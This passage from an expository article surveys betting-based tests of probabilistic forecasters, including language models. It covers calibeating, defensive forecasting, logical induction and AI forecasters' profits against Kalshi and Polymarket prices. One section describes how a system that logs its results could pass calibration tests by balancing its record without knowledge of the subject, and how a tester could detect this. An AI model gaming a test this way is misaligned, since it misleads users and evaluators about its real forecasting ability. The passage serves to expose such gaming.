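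*Can theories be tested?* shows that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass, with high probability, every polynomial-time test that an informed one would pass. The computational defence therefore works only when the outcomes are hard to compute, and it is difficult to say whether that is true of elections or share prices.

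### Calibration and refinement

A different response is to accept that calibration is cheap and look at refinement, the other part of the Brier score. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, calculate both parts by grouping the questions by stated price and finding how often the events in each group happened:

- The calibration score is the average squared distance between the price and the frequency in its group.
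- The refinement score is the average squared distance between each outcome and the frequency in its group.

Within a group, the average squared distance from outcomes to the price equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from their mean to the price. Averaging over all groups gives Brier score = refinement + calibration. The table applies this to three forecasters when it rains every second day:

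| Says on wet days | Says on dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 0.75 on wet days and 0.25 on dry days separates them perfectly but is too cautious. A bettor who sees only the prices soon learns to buy at 0.75 and sell at 0.25, which multiplies the bettor's capital by 1.33 each day and reaches a twentyfold gain in 11 days. The bettor never profits on average from the forecaster who always says 0.50. A betting test of calibration therefore rejects the forecaster who can tell which days will be wet and passes the one who knows only the long-run average.

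The rejected forecaster's fault is also easy to fix. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 0.70, the Brier score for those days is 0.33. Relabelling them all as 0.40 lowers it to 0.24, a reduction equal to the calibration score of 0.09. That correction needs hindsight, but one can instead replace each forecast with the frequency of events on the previous occasions when the forecaster gave it. Foster and Hart call this calibeating and prove that it achieves the same reduction in the long run, for any forecasts and any sequence of outcomes.

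Someone with no knowledge of a subject can therefore improve a language model's miscalibrated forecasts by keeping records and relabelling the forecasts to match. Relabelling cannot improve refinement, because if a model gives every event a probability of 0.50, the record-keeper cannot use the forecasts to separate likely events from unlikely ones. No single refinement score is good for every set of events. Every forecaster of a fair coin scores 0.25, so a tester has to know how predictable the events were or compare the model with another forecaster.

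### Bettors with more information

The bettor in a calibration test uses only prices, while a stronger bettor also uses facts about each question, such as the season or the latest poll. A forecaster with access to the same facts can also prevent this bettor from profiting, by the same continuity argument, but here doing so improves the forecasts.

Let f be a rival forecast. For each question,

(y − p)² − (y − f)² = 2(f − p)(y − p) − (f − p)².

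The left side is how much better the rival's Brier score is than the forecaster's. The first term on the right is twice the profit of a bettor who stakes f − p, the difference between the rival's forecast and the stated price. If that bettor makes no profit overall, the rival's Brier score can't be better. So how much a forecaster proves by denying bettors a profit depends on what those bettors know.

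*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, August 2026) turned this into an algorithm. The algorithm sets prices so that bettors gain little by basing their stakes on any of a collection of simple predictors or on the price itself. As a result, on every sequence, its Brier score comes close to that of the best weighted combination of the simple predictors, within a limit on the size of the weights. In tests on four real data streams, it had the lowest Brier score on two, roughly tied for the lowest on the third and came within 0.001 of the lowest on the fourth. Competing methods that maintain 100 or more predictors took 20 to 66 times as long per forecast.

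The algorithm still doesn't predict events by understanding them. It extracts whatever useful information the simple predictors contain, and if they contain none, its forecasts will be poor. If its errors stay large, its record provides evidence that the predictors are the reason, because none of them does much better than chance when each past question is weighted by the size of the algorithm's error on it.

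### When a language model could pass this way

Defensive forecasting works only if the forecaster sees outcomes between forecasts and can anticipate the bettor's strategy. A language model with fixed weights that answers each question in a separate chat can't use it, because the model never receives the outcomes of its earlier forecasts. Qiao and Valiant make the same point about classifiers that label all their cases in one batch, which can't cover up errors on some cases by adjusting the others. If bettors fail to profit from the language model's forecasts over several hundred new questions, defensive forecasting is not the explanation. The model may still have passed by repeating long-run averages, which requires no feedback.

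The forecaster's coin works because the forecaster uses its record of errors to choose the two prices. The ordinary sampling noise that makes a model's answers vary from run to run can't replace the coin, because it is unrelated to that record.

The objection does apply to systems that track their results. An agent with a log of its settled forecasts could run the algorithm of Vovk and colleagues in a few lines of code. A company could also put such a program between the model and its users, or keep releasing new versions until one passes a public test with a known betting rule. Feedback is slow in the last case, because each release is only one round, and for any system that forecasts events a year ahead.

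Calibeating shows that adjusting to past results can be good for users, so a tester shouldn't treat every adjustment as cheating. The tester should instead check whether the price depends on the subject. One way is to give the system a false result for an earlier, unrelated question and see how far its next price moves. In the five-round example, the fifth price was 0.42. If the event in round four had happened, the fifth price would have been 0.86, whatever the fifth question was about. A forecaster that had learned it was generally too cautious might reasonably move its price a little after such a result. But one that doubles its probability for an election result because a rain forecast came true is only balancing its record.

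## Bettors with limited computing power

De Finetti's theorem doesn't limit what a bettor can compute. But a bettor who knew every theorem of arithmetic could make a Dutch book against any forecaster that a computer could run, and one who could check every combination of everyday claims would beat nearly any forecaster meant to be informative. A standard that real forecasters can meet must therefore limit the bettor's computing power as well as the budget.

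### Why full coherence is out of reach

Suppose a forecaster prices two claims about a party of six people. It gives 0.40 to the claim that three of them all know one another, and 0.45 to the claim that three of them are all strangers to one another. At least one of these claims is true of any six people, which is not obvious but has a short proof. A bettor who knows this can buy a contract on each claim, each paying $1 if the claim is true, for a total of 85 cents. The bettor then collects at least $1 whoever the guests are, and the forecaster loses money because it missed the theorem.

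The bettor could also prove this theorem by brute force. Six people form 15 pairs, so there are only 32,768 patterns of who knows whom. A party of 45 has 990 pairs and about 10²⁹⁸ patterns, too many for any computer to check one by one. If somebody proved a similar theorem about larger parties, prices that look harmless today would allow a Dutch book.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who wrote in 1990 that a bettor needs only one logical fact that the forecaster lacks. They also give the extreme case of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent forecaster must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

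Checking coherence is hard even for everyday claims. Dragonevskiy cites proofs by Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1988) and by Pitowsky (1991) that the general problem is NP-complete. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 to each of several hundred conditions on a guest list, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes". These prices are coherent exactly when some guest list meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such a list exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. But coherent prices on m claims are always a weighted average of at most m + 1 possible outcomes, so anyone given those outcomes and weights can quickly confirm that the prices are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar avoided the difficulty because their 14 questions about a share had only four possible outcomes.

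A forecaster can sometimes produce coherent but useless prices without any checking. It picks one complete possible outcome, then gives a price of 1 to every claim that is true in that outcome and 0 to the rest.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that the side with more computing power has the advantage when a price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each day. Anyone who has a trader's program can construct prices that fall whenever the trader holds the asset and rise whenever the trader has sold it short. For example, if the price starts at 100 and moves 10% a day, a program that holds one share on the first day and is short one share on the second faces prices of 100, 90 and 99, and loses 19. Conversely, a trader who has the program that sets the prices can compute every move in advance and profit every day. In logical induction, the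 forecaster has this advantage, because only the bettors have to be fast.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion for claims that reasoning alone can settle. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as an answer to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The definition has five parts:

- **Theorems.** Each day n has a finite list of sentences proved so far, and the list never shrinks. For example, it might contain everything that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove in at most n characters.
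- **Prices.** Each day the forecaster gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A program must be able to compute the prices, but it may take as long as it likes.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that writes out a plan for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The plan says how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously.
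- **Worth.** An outcome labels every sentence true or false. It is still possible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. In such an outcome, the trader's worth is the sum of b(v − p) over all its trades so far, where v is 1 if the sentence is true in that outcome and 0 if it is false.
- **Exploitation.** Collect the trader's worth on every day, in every outcome still possible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound.

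A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader exploits these prices, because the trader's worth never falls below −$4.50 and, from day 10 on, rises by 50 cents a day without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of one such sentence at 20 cents each and 10 shares of another at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars total. If someone then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every outcome still possible.

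The continuity rule deals with sentences about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". This sentence behaves like the Oakes–Dawid opponent, so a trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. The rule excludes such traders, as continuity does in defensive forecasting.

### How to construct the prices

The algorithm simulates all the traders at once and sets prices that their combined trades cannot exploit. On each day n it goes through four steps:

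1. List the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that does not produce a valid plan within its limit makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in the list, and trader k starts trading on day k.
2. Copy each trader once for every budget of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any outcome still possible.
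3. Pool the trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to 2 dollars, so the pool can never lose more than that.
4. Find prices at which the pool gains almost nothing in any outcome.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. Because the pool's trades change continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares priced at 1 dollar and sells only shares priced at 0, so it cannot profit. The program searches for fractions that approximate these prices closely enough to limit the pool's gain to at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n and less than 1 dollar in total.

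The calculation is easy for a single sentence. Suppose trader A has weight 1/2 and wants to buy 0.9 − p shares at price p, while trader B has weight 1/4 and wants to buy 0.3 − p. At a price of 0.70, A buys 0.2 shares and B sells 0.4, and these trades cancel after weighting. If B keeps losing, its budget runs down, its trades shrink, and the price moves towards 0.90.

No trader exploits these prices. If one did, one of its copies would have a budget so large that the cap never took effect, and that copy's worth would have no upper bound. The pool holds a fixed fraction of that copy and loses at most 2 dollars on all the others, so the pool's worth would have no upper bound either, which is impossible because the pool gains less than 1 dollar. By the same reasoning, each copy can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Under this limit, trader number 20 could still turn a budget of 1 dollar into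 a profit of about 6 million dollars.

### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone. For example, the price of every sentence converges to a limit, and the limits form a coherent probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the axioms refute.

The prices can also get ahead of the proofs. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and takes ever longer to run on larger inputs. Let sentence n say that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Writing the sentence down is quick, but its proof may not appear until long after day n. Nevertheless, the price of sentence n on day n tends to 1 as n grows:

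1. Suppose it does not. Then for some ε above zero, the price of sentence n on day n is below 1 − ε for infinitely many n.
2. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share and holds it until the proof of that sentence appears.
3. The share is now worth a dollar in every outcome still possible, so the trader has gained at least ε. It then waits for the next such day.
4. The trader never has more than a dollar at risk and gains ε infinitely often, so it exploits the prices. No polynomial-time trader can do that to a logical inductor.

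The full proof smooths the trader's decisions so that they satisfy the continuity rule. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with the example of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after confirming enough earlier ones.

If no fast trader can find a pattern in a series of claims, their prices settle at the overall frequency with which the claims are true. For example, if no fast method helps to predict certain very remote digits of π, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 tends to 10%. In the long run, prices also stop drifting predictably, so today's price matches the forecaster's own expectation of its later price. Reason and colleagues impose the same condition on models that update.

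Calibration is guaranteed only under certain conditions. If the price of the day's sentence is between 0.75 and 0.85 on infinitely many days, and the share of true sentences on those days settles down, it settles between 0.75 and 0.85. But the share might never settle. Suppose questions come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π decides every answer in a block. The right price is always 0.50. Yet each new block makes up about 90% of all questions so far, so the share of true answers rises to about 90% or more after a true block and falls to about 10% or less after a false one. Even an ideal forecaster can therefore look badly calibrated for a very long time when a few facts decide many answers. The average error is sure to vanish if a fast program can work out each answer before the next price is due.

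### Objections and replies

None of these results specifies when it takes effect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller values of ε, looking for a day after the computed one on which the price was still 1 − ε or less. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds.

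The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds its prices by trying out lists of fractions and testing each list against every relevant combination of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

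For judging a language model, it matters more that the criterion permits any finite loss. If someone replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount in a million days. So no finite set of answers can meet or violate the criterion. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after day one million, its prices up to that day would be the same, but it would no longer be guaranteed to meet the criterion.

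Defenders reply that general theories of learning are usually like this. Bayesian reasoners also take longer to find a hypothesis they initially thought improbable, and no method can tell two theories apart before their predictions differ. Defenders add that the construction offers more than the criterion requires, since it limits each trader's total gains. If simple programs come early in the list, the limit is tightest for simple patterns.

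These replies defend logical induction well as a proof that a forecaster can have all these properties at once. They also show that any useful guarantee for a finite period would have to come from the order and weights of the traders, which the criterion doesn't specify. They don't help a tester who has only a few thousand answers from a language model.

A different objection concerns the limit prices. Suppose a forecaster could skip to the end and state them from the first day. They are perfectly coherent, yet a trader can exploit them:

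1. Take an endless series of yes-or-no sentences that the axioms leave completely open. The first m of them can turn out in 2^m ways. The prices of these combinations add up to 1, so at least one of them costs no more than 2^(−m).
2. A trader goes through all the combinations for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and buys a dollar's worth of the next combination.
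3. The prices never change, so each sale returns the dollar, and the trader never risks more than that.
4. A dollar's worth of shares priced at 2^(−m) would pay at least 2^m dollars, and the axioms never rule that outcome out. The trader's possible worth therefore has no upper bound.

Nobody ever pays this trader, because its large gains are only possible ones and it gives each of them up the next day. One proposed repair is to ignore gains that arise only in a set of outcomes with total probability zero. Another is to require that the trader's worth grows and stays high, but this is probably not enough. A trader could follow a single branch that gets cheaper at every step, spend half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on along it, and keep all the shares. If that branch turned out to be true, the trader's worth would grow forever. The result suggests that the criterion is stricter than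 necessary about claims that never settle. It does not affect tests on settled questions, which count only winnings that somebody has to pay.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the theory depends on one formal system of axioms and does not use the link between a general claim and its instances. They propose a game in which the holder of a contract on "some number has this property" may pick finitely many numbers and exchange the contract for one that says at least one of them has the property. For "every number has this property", the other side picks the numbers. Repeated exchanges lead to a claim that someone can check. But the price reflects what traders would pay to play the game, which may differ from how likely they think the claim is.

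### Traders limited to a few linked claims

A tester with a finite list of answers can limit the number of claims in each bet instead of the bettor's running time. Dragonevskiy arranges such bettors on a ladder. On rung k, a bettor may bet on at most k claims at a time, and an accepted rule of inference must link the claims. Rung 2 covers a claim and its negation, or two phrasings of one claim. Rung 3 adds groups such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C".

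The most profit a trader on rung k can guarantee is the largest arbitrage profit available from any single linked group of up to k claims. The trader therefore has no guaranteed profit exactly when every such group is coherent on its own, a condition called local consistency. Traders on higher rungs can guarantee at least as much profit, because they can also make every bet available on lower rungs.

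For a fixed k, the computation needed for checking grows only as a polynomial in the number of claims. Among 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, and each takes one small linear programme to check. If the claims are logically unrelated, a full check would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, or about 10³⁰.

Local consistency can miss contradictions that involve more claims. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each vote for one of two candidates, and a model gives 0.80 to each of these claims:

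- Ann and Ben vote differently.
- Ben and Cal vote differently.
- Ann and Cal vote differently.

Suppose three voters each choose between two options, and for each pair of voters there is a contract on the claim that they vote differently. Any two of these claims can be true or false in any combination, so no bet on just two of them guarantees a profit. But at least two of the voters must agree, so at most two of the three claims are true. A bettor who sells all three contracts for a total of $2.40 pays out at most $2, which guarantees a profit of 0.133 per unit of stake. If there are instead 101 voters in a ring, and each claim is that one voter votes differently from the next, even a trader limited to 100 claims finds no guaranteed profit.

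Errors are easier to control in chains of reasoning, because checking each step separately is enough to limit the total error. Suppose each step combines the previous conclusion with one further premise. If no bet on a single step earns more than 0.001 per unit of stake, the price of that step's conclusion can fall short of what its premises require by at most 0.003, because such a bet needs three contracts. If a chain starts from a claim priced at 0.95 and takes ten steps, each with a further premise priced at 0.99, then by a theorem of Dragonevskiy's the final conclusion must have a price of at least 0.95 − 10 × (0.01 + 0.003) = 0.82.

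The ladder keeps the exact guaranteed profit of a Dutch book and gives results for a finite set of answers. However, it doesn't require prices to improve with experience or to anticipate later proofs, and the tester has to supply the rules that link the claims. As with any test of coherence, a forecaster who consistently believes that the Earth is flat can pass every rung.

### Bounded inductive rationality

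Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, keep the competition between programs but judge an agent by the rewards it earns. In each round the agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The competing programs, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

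- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. On those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can either take a known sum x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses always recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 0.50. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests will confirm these promises, so its estimate must also approach or exceed 0.50. The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, so it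 has to earn that much, which it can do only by betting when x is below 0.50 and taking the known sum when x is above 0.50, with rare exceptions.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth, but all hypotheses receive small allowances so that they can eventually bid again. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(t·i²) in round t.

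The choice of allowance makes a large difference in practice. On this schedule, a tenth hypothesis that starts with nothing needs more than 10²⁵ rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.60. With √t in place of t, it needs about 940. But over those 940 rounds, the agent's estimates could exceed its rewards by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.013 on the slower schedule. Both schedules satisfy the theory's conditions, so here too its guarantees give little information about any fixed number of rounds.

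The agent needs much less computing power than a logical inductor. If all the hypotheses run within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent running within the same limit can satisfy the conditions for all those hypotheses.

The agent also has some protection against Dutch books. If an option always pays at least a certain amount, and a fast program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. So nobody can keep taking money from an agent that can decline bets. But the agent estimates only the reward of the option it chooses. It also needs a reward after every choice, which a language model answering in separate chats never receives. The conditions don't make the agent's estimates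 coherent with one another either, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could.

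## Rival forecasters and market prices

A coherent, calibrated forecaster can still lose money to someone who knows more about the subject. A language model's likely opponents are professional forecasters, other AI systems, and the traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet real money on elections, economic figures, sport and the weather.

### Turning a better score into a profit

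Anyone whose forecast has a better expected proper score than the quoted price can turn that advantage into an expected profit, provided that the market is liquid enough. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove this and give the betting rule. The rule uses only the two forecasts, so the bettor doesn't have to know the true probability. For one contract and the Brier score, the bettor stakes 2(r − p), where p is the quoted price and r is the bettor's own forecast. The expected profit then has three parts:

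profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

- The score gap is the bettor's expected score minus that of the quoted price.
- The divergence measures how far apart the two forecasts are. For the Brier score it is (r − p)².
- The liquidity loss is the extra cost that arises because a large order moves the price.

Suppose an AI quotes 0.70, a rival says 0.60, and the true probability is 0.55. The rival sells 0.2 contracts, which loses 6 cents if the event happens and gains 14 cents if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 3 cents. The expected Brier penalties are 0.27 for the AI and 0.25 for the rival, so 2 of the 3 cents are score gap. The other cent is divergence. With the same two forecasts, other true probabilities give different results:

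| True probability | Score gap | Divergence | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.68 | −0.006 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | −0.020 | 0.010 | −0.010 |

The stake depends on the proper score used. Every proper score comes from a convex function, and the stake on each outcome is the slope of that function at the bettor's forecast minus its slope at the price. For the log score in a market with one contract, the stake is the log odds of the forecast minus the log odds of the price, so the rival in the example would sell 0.44 contracts.

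The decomposition also holds for actual outcomes, as the earlier identity for the Brier score showed.

The divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly when a bettor trades against an automated market maker, such as the logarithmic one. For example, if the true probability is 0.55, a bettor who moves a logarithmic market maker's price from 0.70 to 0.60 expects to earn 0.045, the difference between the two prices' expected log scores.

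### What a rival's profit proves

Whether a bet on a single yes-or-no contract is profitable on average depends only on the direction of the bet. A rival who forecasts 0.60 and bets against the AI's forecast of 0.70 profits on average whenever the true probability is below 0.70, even if it is above 0.65 and the AI is therefore more accurate. Gu and colleagues give a starker example, in which the price is 0.50, the bettor forecasts 0.90, and the true probability is 0.60. The bettor gains an average of 10 cents per contract, even though the forecast is three times as far from the true probability as the price is.

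Steady profits therefore show that the prices are wrong in a direction the rival can identify, but not that anyone should adopt the rival's forecasts. A user who switched from the AI's 0.50 to the rival's 0.90 would be worse off, while one who moved a quarter of the way, to 0.60, would be exactly right. In general, if Brier stakes make money on average, moving the AI's prices a small enough step towards the rival's forecasts will improve the AI's Brier score.

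Two forecasters can profit from each other. If the true probability is 0.65, the rival gains on average by selling at the AI's price of 0.70, and the AI would gain by buying at the rival's price of 0.60. With Brier stakes, the two expected profits add up to twice the squared difference between the forecasts, so whenever they disagree, at least one forecaster can profit at the other's prices. To never lose to any rival, an AI would have to agree with all of them or be right every time they differed.

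A rival that is more accurate than the market prices can also lose money, but only when there are more than two outcomes or when trading has costs. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prices of three outcomes are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the rival forecasts 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The rival has a slightly better Brier score than the prices. A Kelly bettor who believes the rival's forecasts buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts on the three outcomes with each dollar, and these pay back 72 cents on average. The Brier stakes would earn 14 cents on average.

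Gu and colleagues explain that the Kelly bettor treats a mistaken forecast as the truth. A fuller explanation is that a Kelly bettor profits on average when they have the better log score, and this rival has the worse one because it gave only 0.04 to an outcome with a probability of 0.80. So a rival's losses may come from a betting rule that doesn't match the score used to call the rival accurate. Gu and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial changes, their rule is the only one that profits in every case where the bettor has the better score.

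### Fees, spreads and thin trading

On a real exchange, even the right betting rule may not make a profit after fees. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading programs on past Kalshi markets, an immediate trade at price p costs 7% of p(1 − p) in fees. That is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 1.47 cents at 70. An order that waits for another trader to accept it costs a quarter as much in fees, but it may never be filled.

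Suppose a contract trades at about 70 cents but is worth 68. If the best offer from a buyer is 69 cents, a seller gains an average of 1 cent before paying a 1.5-cent fee, so the market's error is too small to exploit. Under the rule of Gu and colleagues, a bettor whose forecast lies between the buying and selling prices doesn't trade.

In a thin market, the quoted price applies to only a few contracts. Suppose a bettor wants to sell 100 contracts worth 55 cents each, but buyers will take only 20 at 70 cents and the other 80 at 58 cents. The sale brings in $60.40 instead of $70, so the expected profit falls from $15 to $5.40, a liquidity loss of $9.60.

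A tester who bets on paper against a language model's stated probabilities avoids these costs, because the tester can assume unlimited trading at the stated price. Paper bets therefore measure accuracy better than market profits do, but a real trader could not collect some of the paper profits. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes an automated system that copies the trades of successful Polymarket accounts. Between 13 and 24 October 2026, the system's paper account made 283 purchases and gained about 44 dollars, while its live account made 20 purchases and lost about 3 dollars. The two accounts made different trades, and 20 purchases are very few, so luck could explain the difference as easily as costs.

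### AI systems as traders

Gu and colleagues report that on an earlier leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, every system lost money, although several had better scores than the market. They then simulated several betting rules using 94,453 archived forecasts that 18 combinations of model and prompt had made about Kalshi and Polymarket events. They used real buying and selling prices but assumed that trades don't move them. Five of the 18 combinations had significantly better Brier scores than the market, and for these the Brier rule clearly outperformed simpler ones, such as betting the same amount on every question.

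The table shows results for five of the 18, in dollars per $100 spent on the AI's bets. The last column shows what a bettor who used the market price as a forecast would have made, with stakes of the same size, if the AI's stated probabilities had been the prices. It is calculated from the other columns as the divergence minus the score gap.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | AI's profit at market prices | Market bettor's profit at the AI's prices |
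|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 | 98.0 |

GPT-5.5 made money even though its forecasts were worse than the market's. The last column matters more for judging AI forecasts, because it is positive for all 18. The profits against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are small enough to be luck, but the profit against Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to dismiss as luck. Even an AI that is more accurate than the market can leave out information that the market price contains. By the same calculation, the best fixed mixture would have given Gemini's forecasts a weight of about 70% and the market price about 30%.

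Good calibration didn't ensure a profit either. In a separate set of 11,789 markets, GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of only 0.013, but its bets lost 4.4% even under the most favourable of the three proper rules.

The live trial ran for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, Gemini 3 Pro searched for news, received current market data and gave probabilities for open Kalshi markets, and a program placed orders based on the Brier rule. Other traders accepted 236 of the 396 orders. The account grew from $200 to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

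The live trades on one Kalshi market show where such profits can come from. Traders there put the probability that the US president would sign at least one executive order between 19 and 25 April at 66%. Gemini's forecast was 31%, because the order then in the news dated from 18 April, a day too early to count. The president signed none that week, and the trades earned $19.23.

The trial provides little evidence as a betting test. The budget grew to 1.8 times its starting size, and by Ville's inequality even a bettor with no insight can have up to a 55% chance of reaching that at some point. Gu and colleagues present the trial only as a check that their rule can still make money after real trading costs, which it did. Real traders also have to find mispriced contracts. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), which has AI models trade on both exchanges, the models work from a curated list on Kalshi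 but have to search all of Polymarket themselves.

### Comparing two forecasters over time

A rival who multiplies a budget many times over by betting at the AI's prices has refuted the claim that those prices are right. This doesn't show that the rival forecasts better on average, and a short record can be very misleading about that. Over the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, the Las Vegas betting odds had a Brier score of 0.295 and the statistics site FiveThirtyEight had 0.302. An imaginary fan who gave the winning team a 60% to 80% chance in every game would have beaten both with 0.274.

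The World Series forecasts come from Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, who test the difference in scores directly. They don't assume that either forecaster is right, and they make no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. The scores only have to stay within fixed limits. A simple version of the test works like this:

1. After each question, record d, the rival's score minus the AI's. With Brier scores, d lies between −1 and 1.
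2. Before starting, choose a positive number λ. After t questions, the evidence for the rival is exp(λ × (sum of all d so far) − λ²t/2).
3. If the rival's expected scores have never been better on average than the AI's, this quantity is an e-process, so like a bettor's capital it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

In the example with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.60, the rival's advantage is 0.02 per question, and this version would need about 15,000 questions to confirm it. It needs so many because it allows for differences as large as 1, while d in the example is always −0.07 or 0.13. The main method of Choe and Ramdas adjusts to the observed variation and would need only several hundred questions.

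Average performance matters because few forecasters are better on every question. An earlier test by Henzi and Ziegel (2022) tests the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at least once, which is rarely surprising. Choe and Ramdas applied their own method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, they could say with 95% confidence that the Las Vegas odds had been better on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

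### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems may now forecast as well as the best people, although none of the main comparisons proves it. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for equal accuracy were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest gap. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them.

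Some of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where an AI may be able to look up the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the objection is serious, because a system that copies the market is exactly as hard to profit from as the market itself, even if it adds no information.

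*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared AI systems with a simple program that repeats the market price where there is one and otherwise gives the long-run frequency for that type of question. Of four systems, only Murphy's own was significantly better than the program overall. On the 200 questions with a market price, its lead was too small to be statistically significant.

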